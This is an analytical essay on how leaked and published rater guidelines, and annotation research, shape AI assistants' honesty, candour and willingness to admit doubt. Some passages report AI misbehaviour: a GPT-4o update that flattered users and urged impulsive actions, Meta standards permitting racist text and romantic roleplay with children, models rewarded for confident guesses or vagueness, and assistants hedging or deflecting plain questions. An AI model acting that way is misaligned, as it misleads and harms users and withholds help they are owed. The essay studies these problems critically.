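These rules sort requests by how much harm an answer could do, with little regard for truth. The essay request, for instance, rests on a false generalisation about what all gay people want. In its 2022 instructions, OpenAI told raters that an assistant should correct a false premise, whereas Surge wanted a refusal. A refusal avoids writing something false, but it doesn't correct the user's belief unless the assistant explains what is wrong with the request.

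The burglary rule makes the assistant slightly less candid, since it has to hold back detail. The assistant could tell the user that it is keeping the answer general, or it could give a vague answer and let the user assume that this is all it knows. None of the rules in Futurism's summary covers that choice. The summary also includes no quotes from the guidelines on medical advice, where rules about accuracy would matter most.

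Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". Parts of it may well be that old, but someone at Surge was still revising it in July 2024. Surge also defended the provocative examples by saying that "our models learn what dangerous looks like" from them, which sounds more like training than research. Surge's statement doesn't settle whether the company ever gave the document to raters on a client's project. If it didn't, the document had no influence on Claude or any other assistant.

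### False statements with a disclaimer at Meta

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" is the longest of these documents, at more than 200 pages. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on it in August 2025. It defines the chatbot behaviour that Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it.

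Under these standards, Meta's assistant may write false content as long as it explicitly acknowledges that the content is untrue. For example, with a disclaimer, it could write an article alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia, a claim Meta describes as "verifiably false".

A clearly labelled falsehood doesn't deceive the user who asked for it, so the rule is compatible with honesty towards that user. It protects other readers less, because the user can delete the disclaimer and post the article. The rule also works only when the assistant knows that its statement is false. An assistant that wrongly believes water boils at 85 °C on Everest will not add a disclaimer, and most false statements that users receive are probably mistakes of this kind.

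Horwitz found the standards less protective on race. Meta banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics. Under that exception, the assistant could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people", and Horwitz mentions no disclaimer for this case. The standards therefore seem to have required a disclaimer for a false claim about one royal but not for a false claim about millions of people. Defamation law might explain the difference, since a living person can sue. If so, the disclaimer was meant more to reduce Meta's legal risk than to keep readers from being misled.

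Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling material differs from one that produces it. Douek thought the legal question was still open but the moral difference was clear.

It is harder to establish how far the standards went on medical misinformation. Reuters reported that they let Meta's chatbots "generate false medical information", and Horwitz's article illustrates this with the labelled falsehood about a royal's health. Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* describes the standards as permitting "inaccurate medical advice", which would be considerably worse. Whether Meta let an assistant give a sick person false advice without a disclaimer matters much more, and the royal example doesn't settle it.

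Meta prohibited definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice in language such as "I recommend". This rule limits how firmly the assistant may give advice, but it doesn't require the assistant to be accurate. For example, "Doctors usually treat this with vitamin C" is not a recommendation, but it could be dangerously wrong.

Meta also noted that the standards don't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. They set a minimum, so a rater can use them to reject an unacceptable answer but not to decide which of two acceptable answers is better. Preference labels require that decision, so a rater comparing the two Everest answers would need another guideline, which might have been much stricter about accuracy.

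Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", although many departments had approved them. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters had raised. The company had no comment on the race and royal examples, and declined to share the updated document.

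### Warmth and sycophancy in Project Lily

The most recent leak, from September 2026, concerns OpenAI's Project Lily. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system, and spoke to someone who works with the prompts. The guide defines an excellent response as accurate help in an "appropriately warm" style, without ranking accuracy and warmth. Other internal documents partly clarify the priority, because they show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A rater who follows both the guide and these documents would presumably consider warmth inappropriate when it means endorsing a user's mistake.

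OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) had already explained publicly why the company cared about this. It describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made the GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns.

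The instruction against sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of a hidden policy, since it puts a public position into practice. OpenAI also publishes its *Model Spec* (2025), which it says it does partly to be more open about how it shapes its models' behaviour. But users couldn't read the guide that tells raters how to apply the company's general aims to a particular set of answers.

The same internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT not to anthropomorphise itself, meaning not to present itself as human. The rule is partly about truthfulness. If ChatGPT told a nervous café owner "I felt just the same when I opened my first café", the reply would be warm but false. DeepMind similarly barred Sparrow from claiming to have feelings.

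Project Lily raters also sometimes see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, which gives them some help in judging candour. If the summary showed that the café's owner was about to sign a lease, a rater would have good reason to prefer the answer that pointed out the missing rent.

Having raters summarise the user's request before rating could have the opposite effect. A rater who has typed "wants a stronger opening paragraph" may well consider a warning about the budget off topic.

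OpenAI's response was about privacy. It told Cox that it runs conversations through a model that removes personal information before contractors see them, and conceded that the model can make mistakes. 404 Media, the outlet Cox writes for, asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting. Anthropic presumably gives those reviewers instructions.

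### Are the leaked rules laxer than the published ones?

The leaked rules on accuracy sound worse in a news story than they do beside the instructions that developers published themselves.

| A rater's question | Published instructions | Leaked instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How carefully should I check facts? | Do some light research if you don't know the topic (Hugging Face, 2023) | Use what you know or a quick web search (Google, 2023) |
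| Does a small error matter? | A much more helpful answer can outweigh it, except in high-stakes domains (OpenAI, 2022) | A wrong film date is minor (Google, 2023) |
| What if I don't understand the topic? | Skip the task (OpenAI, 2022; Hugging Face, 2023) | Rate the parts you understand and add a note (Google, for Gemini) |
| May the assistant write something false on request? | Yes, during training (OpenAI, 2022) | Yes, with a disclaimer (Meta, 2025) |
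| What if the user is wrong? | Refute false premises (OpenAI, 2022) | Don't be sycophantic (OpenAI, 2026) |

Google's rule about a quick web search was fairly ordinary for its time. Lambert asked for about as much at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's researchers doubted that their crowd workers checked many facts. Treating some errors as minor is also common, as in Mercor's sample rubric and OpenAI's three-part test. Meta's disclaimer rule was stricter in one respect than OpenAI's approach to InstructGPT. InstructGPT could write dishonest text if a user asked for it, and there was no general requirement to label that text.

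The guidelines differ most clearly on what raters should do when a task is beyond their expertise. OpenAI and Hugging Face let them skip it, while Google told Gemini's raters to continue. Rating an answer about drug interactions on style may add misleading information, whereas skipping it adds no information. The guidelines' differences on high-stakes topics are less clear. OpenAI told raters not to trade accuracy for helpfulness on medical questions. Google gave raters a medical example in its evidence task, but Alba reports no similar exception to Google's rule on quick checks.

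In Nvidia's HelpSteer, raters would have lowered the answer's correctness score because of the *Moonwalker* date, and whoever trained a model on the data could then have decided how much weight to give correctness. Google's instructions instead had raters make that decision while judging helpfulness, and specified in advance what it should be.

Some of these differences may come from timing, since most of the published instructions date from 2021 to 2023 and most of the leaks are later. OpenAI's concern with sycophancy in 2026 probably has more to do with the failed GPT-4o update than with the document being private. The fairest comparison is between Google's Bard instructions and the guidelines that Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia published in the same year, and there the private rules look about as careful as the public ones.

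### The limits of leaks as evidence

Readers see only what a source chose to pass on and a reporter chose to quote. Meta's standards fill more than 200 pages, but the public has seen only a few sentences. Reporters look for the worst lines and would have little reason to quote a page that told contractors to check every date. The lack of accuracy rules in a news summary therefore doesn't show that Surge had none. Bloomberg did better than most by linking to the instructions alongside its article, so readers could see the quotations in context.

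Published guidelines have the opposite problem, because the company chooses what to release and has an interest in looking careful. Leaked and published documents are more convincing when they agree than either is alone. On this basis, it seems fairly safe to say that in 2022 and 2023 developers didn't expect raters to check facts thoroughly when judging helpfulness.

A leaked page also rarely comes with an explanation of how the company used the resulting labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had different priorities for training and evaluation. If only the training instructions had leaked, reporters could have written that OpenAI ranked truth below helpfulness. That would have described the document correctly but missed what OpenAI said it really cared about. Google may have been making the same point in its reply about Bard, but it didn't give enough detail for anyone to check.

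The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like Meta's "some of the best documentation out there" of how these systems can be expected to behave. They are more specific than most public statements, but they record what a company wanted at the time of writing, and practice can differ. Stone admitted that Meta's enforcement of its rules on chatbots' conversations with minors was inconsistent.

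Raters can also ignore the rules. In a second report on OpenAI's contractors, Cox wrote that some had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies and who sometimes picked answers at random and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose. A reward model can't learn a guideline from such labels, however carefully the company worded it.

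## How far does wording change the ratings people give?

A guideline can influence an assistant only by changing the labels, so it matters whether raters respond to how the guideline is worded. Researchers have run good experiments on this, but mostly with tasks such as labelling tweets or photographs of meals, not assistant answers.

### Short rules and detailed ones

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply the author's rule, from descriptive ones, under which raters give their own judgement. A social media company that wants software to enforce its hate speech policy needs a prescriptive guideline, while a researcher studying how opinions on hate speech vary needs a descriptive one.

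The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also affects what a disagreement between raters means. Disagreement under a prescriptive one means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, while under a descriptive one it may be what the researcher hoped to measure. Röttger and colleagues complained that most datasets follow neither approach, so their labels represent neither a policy nor a range of opinions.

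In one study, 60 crowd workers in the UK labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and the instructions differed by group.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
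| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each called a random 80% of tweets harmless would agree 68% of the time without reading any of them. Agreement of 74% is therefore only a little better than guessing.

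The control group's results are the most informative. Its raters got a prescriptive question and a reasonable definition (abuse aimed at a protected group or its members), yet they agreed no more than the raters who gave their personal feelings. Raters within each group also tended to disagree about the same tweets, so the control group probably used their own opinions. Many published rules on honesty are about as short as the control group's definition, including Anthropic's instruction to reward only honest replies. If honesty ratings work the same way, raters given such a short rule will use their own idea of honesty, even if the company intended otherwise.

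The experiment probably exaggerates how much detailed guidelines change ratings of ordinary material. Röttger and colleagues chose tweets on which earlier raters had split two to one, and wording can more easily change ratings of such disputed tweets. Raters can look up a fact such as a boiling point, but not whether a tweet is hateful or an answer is candid. Detailed rules may therefore help more with rating candour than with rating truthfulness.

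Raters can also agree closely on the wrong answer. If a detailed guideline told them to reward confidence, they might reach a kappa of 0.78 while preferring the wrong Everest answer.

### Examples and questions

Detailed guidelines usually contain worked examples, and people may copy more from these than the author intends. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowd workers wrote the test questions after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. In a typical dataset, about 73% of the examples shared one pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the workers' questions.

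In one set of questions about the duration of events, every example shown to the workers used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the questions they wrote, though they could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration". The subject, rather than the examples, might have caused this pattern, so Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples for two of the datasets. The pattern was much rarer without examples.

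These workers were writing questions, not rating answers. Their task was most like the stage of training an assistant when raters write answers for supervised fine-tuning. If every sample answer in the guideline begins "It depends", raters may start their own answers that way even when the question has a plain answer. Whether examples influence raters as much when they compare two finished answers is less clear. If they do, Google's ruling that a wrong date for *Moonwalker* was minor may have led raters to forgive wrong dates in general.

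The form of the question can affect ratings even when the criteria stay the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each item, 20 crowd workers who had not seen the code said which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three. Another 20 workers per item read the code and said whether the item broke it.

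People who were asked about the rule found fewer violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Giving the first group more context, such as telling them the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a wrong verdict could harm someone.

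Balagopalan and colleagues call their factual questions "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently. By Balagopalan's definition, both of Röttger's approaches are descriptive, because both ask people to identify hate speech, not to decide whether a post violates a policy.

For an assistant, the equivalent questions might be "Does this answer contain a false statement?" and "Does this answer break our rule against misleading users?" DeepMind asked Sparrow's raters whether the chatbot had broken a rule, while Nvidia had raters score correctness. With a 20-point gap between such questions, 60% of raters could fault an answer under one wording and only 40% under the other.

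The gap is probably smaller for assistant answers. Of the four settings, the online comments are the most like assistant answers, and only 3.5% of them received significantly different verdicts under the two methods, compared with 37.8% of the meals. Raters may also feel less need to be lenient with a chatbot than with a person, such as a tenant who owns a dog.

### What high agreement can hide

Companies often use agreement to check raters and guidelines, as OpenAI did when it hired raters for InstructGPT. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested whether separate groups that tune their guidelines for high agreement end up agreeing with each other. They used chatbot replies, though these were short turns in everyday conversations, written by models such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot 2.

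In a study of a procedure called LEAP, six pairs of researchers received the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities: appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The members of each pair rated 50 replies separately on a five-point scale, then spent up to half an hour discussing the ones they disagreed on. Two pairs re-rated the same replies until their average kappa reached 0.7 and then moved to new ones. The other four pairs moved to new replies after every discussion and never reached 0.7.

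The pairs built up different rulings on hard cases. Two pairs started from the same definition of information content, which didn't mention truth, but one came to reward specific replies, while the other rewarded length and factual correctness. The reply "Water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Everest" could do well under the first pair's guideline because it is specific, but lose points under the second's because it is false.

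Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowd workers, who rated a common set of 400 chatbot replies. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a direct test, because people judged the same replies under different guidelines. For the guidelines from the four pairs that hadn't repeated their ratings, average kappa for humanlikeness was 0.37 among workers who shared a guideline and 0.22 between workers who had different ones. The figures were 0.31 and 0.22 for information content, and 0.42 and 0.38 for appropriateness, which all the pairs had understood in much the same way. The other two guidelines showed a similar gap for humanlikeness but no clear one for information content.

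The guideline made some difference, mainly where the definition left room for interpretation. But sharing a guideline removed only a small part of the disagreement, even though all the workers had reached a kappa of 0.7 with the researchers in a trial.

Lee and colleagues conclude that pursuing high agreement can cause groups to diverge. Their results are stronger evidence that the pairs failed to converge, because agreement was already higher within pairs than between them by the end of the first round. The pairs may have understood the definitions differently from the start.

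"Honest" is probably more like "information content" than "appropriateness", since people can reasonably disagree about what it covers. Two companies could both report high agreement on honesty while one rewards hedging and the other penalises it, and checking whether raters are consistent wouldn't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may consistently take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In the café example, the first rater would want the assistant to mention the missing rent, while the second might prefer a warm compliment on the plan.

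### Where the text runs out

No guideline covers every case, so raters have to settle some themselves. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* and compare it to that of judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles.

In one of their examples, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. A rater who prioritizes accuracy might choose an answer that lists some serious possible causes and urges the user to see a doctor, while one who prioritizes reassurance might choose an answer that promises the user is healthy and recommends sleep. Both aims are reasonable, but the second rater has rewarded a claim that the assistant can't support.

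To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues examined human labels on assistant answers in two public datasets. One was the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, and the other was PKU-SafeRLHF, which also concerns safety. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. Every pair of answers then fell into one of three groups:

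- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

In about 15 to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted and raters had to decide which mattered more. Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters sided with each principle against each of the others, then used the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of answers, to turn those counts into priority scores. No principle won every conflict, but in the Anthropic data the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

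When the principles agreed on the better answer, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, or 20.0% when they judged helpfulness alone. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrariness", which seems too harsh, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles and Anthropic had mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "harmless" meant. The figures measure how often raters disagreed with an outside set of rules as GPT-4o read them. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the principles' consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own readings.

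One of the principles, on honesty, is that an AI should "never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity". Its short name in the paper is "Be confident in responses". A rater who saw only the short name might reward a confident guess over "I don't know", which is the opposite of what the full principle requires. Neither version gives credit for an answer like "Probably around 70 °C", which is useful and open about its uncertainty.

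A real comparison from the Anthropic data raises a similar problem. A user asked whether people were still trying to convict Donald Trump of inciting a riot. The rater rejected an answer that said the Justice Department was suing Trump over it and chose one that called the question too broad. According to GPT-4o, the principle about confidence also favoured the second answer. The assistant avoided a false statement, but it called a fairly clear question too broad instead of admitting that it didn't know.

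### Raters without a settled view

Discretion is only useful if raters have a view to apply. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this by looking for people who had scored the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for assistant answers, one person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user says "Hello" and the assistant offers to help.

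The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference, 14 a preference the rater constructed on the spot, four a mistake with the task, and one a genuine but unsettled view. Eight of the 44 involved factual questions, and the researchers attributed seven of those to a lack of real preference. Raters who hadn't checked the facts would show much the same inconsistency.

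Guidelines could probably help most with the constructed preferences. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Raters can see such an answer as balanced or evasive, and a guideline could specify which interpretation to use. A rule about honesty would not help with the "Hello" example.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. These raters scored how harmful a user's request was, not how good an assistant's answer was. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters makes the verdicts stricter.

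Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. Part of the link could be mechanical, since someone who scores nearly every request at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. The stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and the researchers leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

The researchers also compared differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently phrased version at 0. These tests changed the wording of the material, not the guideline, but if rephrasing a request can change a score this much, rephrasing the guideline probably can too, at least for raters without a settled view.

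### How should a rule on honesty be worded?

Coyne argues that the wording of guidelines should depend on whether a company wants its raters to extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence about the facts or a community's views, or exercise authority. Each role also calls for different raters and checks.

| Role | Example question, adapted to honesty | Suitable raters | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
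| Extension | Which answer best fits the company's policy on admitting doubt? | People who judge as the designers would | The designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this answer true? | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people feel misled by this answer? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels |
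| Authority | Should the assistant be able to give this answer? | A random, representative sample | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels |

Coyne doesn't think honesty is a single quality, and recommends separate rating processes for separate qualities. Raters should judge factual accuracy, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, by evidence rather than by the company's preferences. Under a rule on truthfulness, they should therefore rely on what they know or can find out, and the company should hire people likely to know.

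Candour is harder to place, and Coyne doesn't assign it a role. The evidence model seems to fit the question of whether café owners would want to hear about the missing rent, since the answer depends on what café owners want. The guideline could include the question "Would most people who made this request want to know about the rent?" How bluntly to mention it is closer to style, which Coyne would largely leave to the company. If most users would rather not hear bad news, evidence about their wishes can't settle whether the assistant should tell them anyway. The company would have to set a policy itself or let a representative group decide.

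OpenAI's 2022 instructions mixed these roles. The test for borderline cases relied on raters' own preferences, but OpenAI had selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. By Coyne's standards, this is self-defeating, because the selection removes some of the independent views the test is meant to collect.

Coyne's treatment of political controversy is more debatable. One example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but assigns the decision to the authority model, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative group could then vote for the assistant to withhold a plain fact, which would make it less candid. To limit the damage, raters with the relevant knowledge could judge whether a statement is true, and the representative group could decide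 only whether the assistant should answer.

Coyne cites survey research in which small changes in wording affected people's answers, but presents no experiment on raters and calls for more research on how instructions affect them. The control group in the hate speech experiment gives reason to doubt that a well-chosen question is enough. Asking raters to apply criteria instead of reporting their personal feelings made no clear difference to agreement unless they also had detailed guidelines.

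A company that wants raters to apply its own policy on doubt will therefore probably have to spell it out and show how it applies to cases like Everest and the café. It should also vary the examples so that raters don't just learn to reward a phrase such as "I'm not certain".

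## Does ranking helpfulness first discourage admitting doubt?

A company that sets a policy on doubt has to decide how much credit an assistant gets for saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of AI models give it none, and that this is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

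### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a test asks for Kalai's birthday and gives one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong date or "I don't know". A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. "Sometime in autumn" would also earn nothing, even though it is true.

Kalai and colleagues would charge for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

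p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, t must be 0.75. The penalty is then 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score simplifies to 4p − 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Score for answering, no penalty | Score for answering, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
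|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

A guideline can create the same incentives as a test. Suppose it ranks helpfulness first, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT's training data, and adds "Mark answers that don't answer the question as unhelpful". Raters will then give "I don't know" the lowest mark. If they also give wrong answers the lowest mark, the model loses nothing by guessing, so it should answer even at 20% confidence. To make the model answer only when it is more than 75% confident, the guideline would have to say something like "Treat one wrong answer as cancelling out three right ones".

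Some written rubrics discourage admitting doubt more than a test with no penalty for wrong answers does. WildBench, a benchmark that uses real user requests and model judges, scores answers from 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may therefore score below a false answer. If so, a model would score higher by guessing even if its guess were certain to be wrong. The other nine benchmarks they reviewed gave "I don't know" no credit.

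Ranking truth first doesn't determine when a model should admit doubt either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the paper, notes that OpenAI publicly ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and calls this ranking vague. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, no answer could be worth 0.01 or 0.99. The model should answer at anything over 1% confidence in the first case, but only over 99% in the second.

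Raters also don't have an answer key. Suppose they catch a share d of the mistakes, and a mistake they miss earns the full point. With the 3-point penalty, the expected score for answering becomes

p + (1 − p) × (1 − 4d)

If raters catch every mistake, the threshold for guessing is still 75%. If they catch half, it drops to 50%. If they catch a quarter or fewer, guessing always scores better than admitting doubt, despite the guideline's penalty.

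### Which mistakes do raters miss?

The share that raters catch can be well below a quarter. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran two experiments with crowd workers. In the first, the workers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four AI models and human writers. One group checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful content
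- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, for example by giving opinions
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered that score. Refusals lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations did. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of texts.

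Factual errors may have had a small effect on the overall scores because raters didn't notice many of them, rather than because people don't care about them. A refusal is obvious, but a rater has to look up a fact to know whether it's wrong. Even the workers who were checking for errors agreed less about facts than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added an instruction to the models' prompts. One version told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Crowd workers checked the answers for errors without seeing the instruction, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

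| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious answers had the fewest errors and the assertive answers had the most, but the crowd workers reported the opposite. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

Crowd workers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate when there was no hidden instruction, and at less than a tenth for assertive answers. If those ratios are roughly the share of mistakes that raters catch, both are below the one-quarter catch rate at which a 3-point penalty stops working. The ratios are rough because the researchers checked fewer answers and knew what they were testing, and some of the crowd workers' reports may have been false alarms. But the instructions told the workers to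 check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so asking for fact-checking clearly wasn't enough.

A third group rated how assertive each answer was. Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), but the study couldn't tell whether either caused the other. Good answers may just sound surer. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They take this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but call it preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

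### Hedged answers and reward models

An answer can be unassertive without admitting doubt in a phrase like "I'm not sure". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such phrases in the public preference datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

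Raters didn't favour expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", either. They chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than towards certainty.

Another possible explanation is that the hedged answers were worse, and a rater who tended to reject them might only have been rejecting mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, while those that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time.

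Their test of the reward model avoids most of this problem. They gave it questions about capital cities with responses phrased in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful phrasing would mean that raters prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time. That is far stronger than the preference in the human labels, so the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of doubt. Capitals are a harsh test, though, because they are plain facts, and even OpenAI's truth-first instructions told raters to mark down hedging on plain facts.

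In both the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning still expressed doubt more often, which suggests that the change came from the preference labels or the reward model.

A reward model that penalises "I'm not sure" doesn't necessarily reward precise claims. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to make answers vaguer or add jargon while changing little else. A vague answer about exercise says that it "supports health", while a specific one says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. For both vagueness and jargon,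 the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, usually because they scored the rewritten answer higher when most people preferred the original.

The training data may explain some of this. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague answers less because they are harder to prove false. An assistant that doesn't know the answer may therefore get a higher reward for being vague than for admitting that.

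Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward models with added examples that marked the vague or jargon-heavy answer as worse, along with similar examples for length, list formatting and flattery. Across all five features, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The retraining changed the labels directly but not what raters read.

### Do these results say anything about written priorities?

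None of these researchers compared raters told to put helpfulness first with raters told to put truth first. Their results mostly show what raters do when the instructions are loose. Hosking and colleagues told the raters giving overall scores to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the answer as users. Zhou and colleagues examined labels collected by other teams, including Anthropic, whose crowd workers mostly used their own idea of helpfulness.

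Ranking helpfulness first may not make assistants less willing to admit doubt, because raters might have put helpfulness first anyway. InstructGPT hedged too much even though its labels put helpfulness first, which doesn't fit the simple claim that this ranking discourages admitting doubt. A specific line about doubt, such as OpenAI's instruction to reward humility, may matter more than the general order of priorities.

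A guideline that ranks helpfulness first can still define a wrong answer as less helpful than no answer. Raters who followed it would reward admitted doubt without ranking truth above helpfulness. The scoring argument applies only when raters treat a non-answer as no better than a mistake. Kalai and colleagues were also writing about benchmarks, not rater guidelines, and they list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations.

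A side result from Hosking and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of instructions. Workers who checked for a list of error types then gave an overall score. Their scores tracked almost every type of error more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, in which asking people to look for particular errors makes those errors count for more in their overall judgment. If so, adding "Is anything here false?" to a form could change preference labels even if the company never used the answers.

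The priming effect is probably smaller than it looks. In the primed group, the same people reported the errors and gave the overall scores, so the errors and scores would have matched more closely even if the list had no influence. Someone who dislikes an answer may mark it down on everything. The first experiment provides direct evidence of this. Workers marked answers to a different request as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

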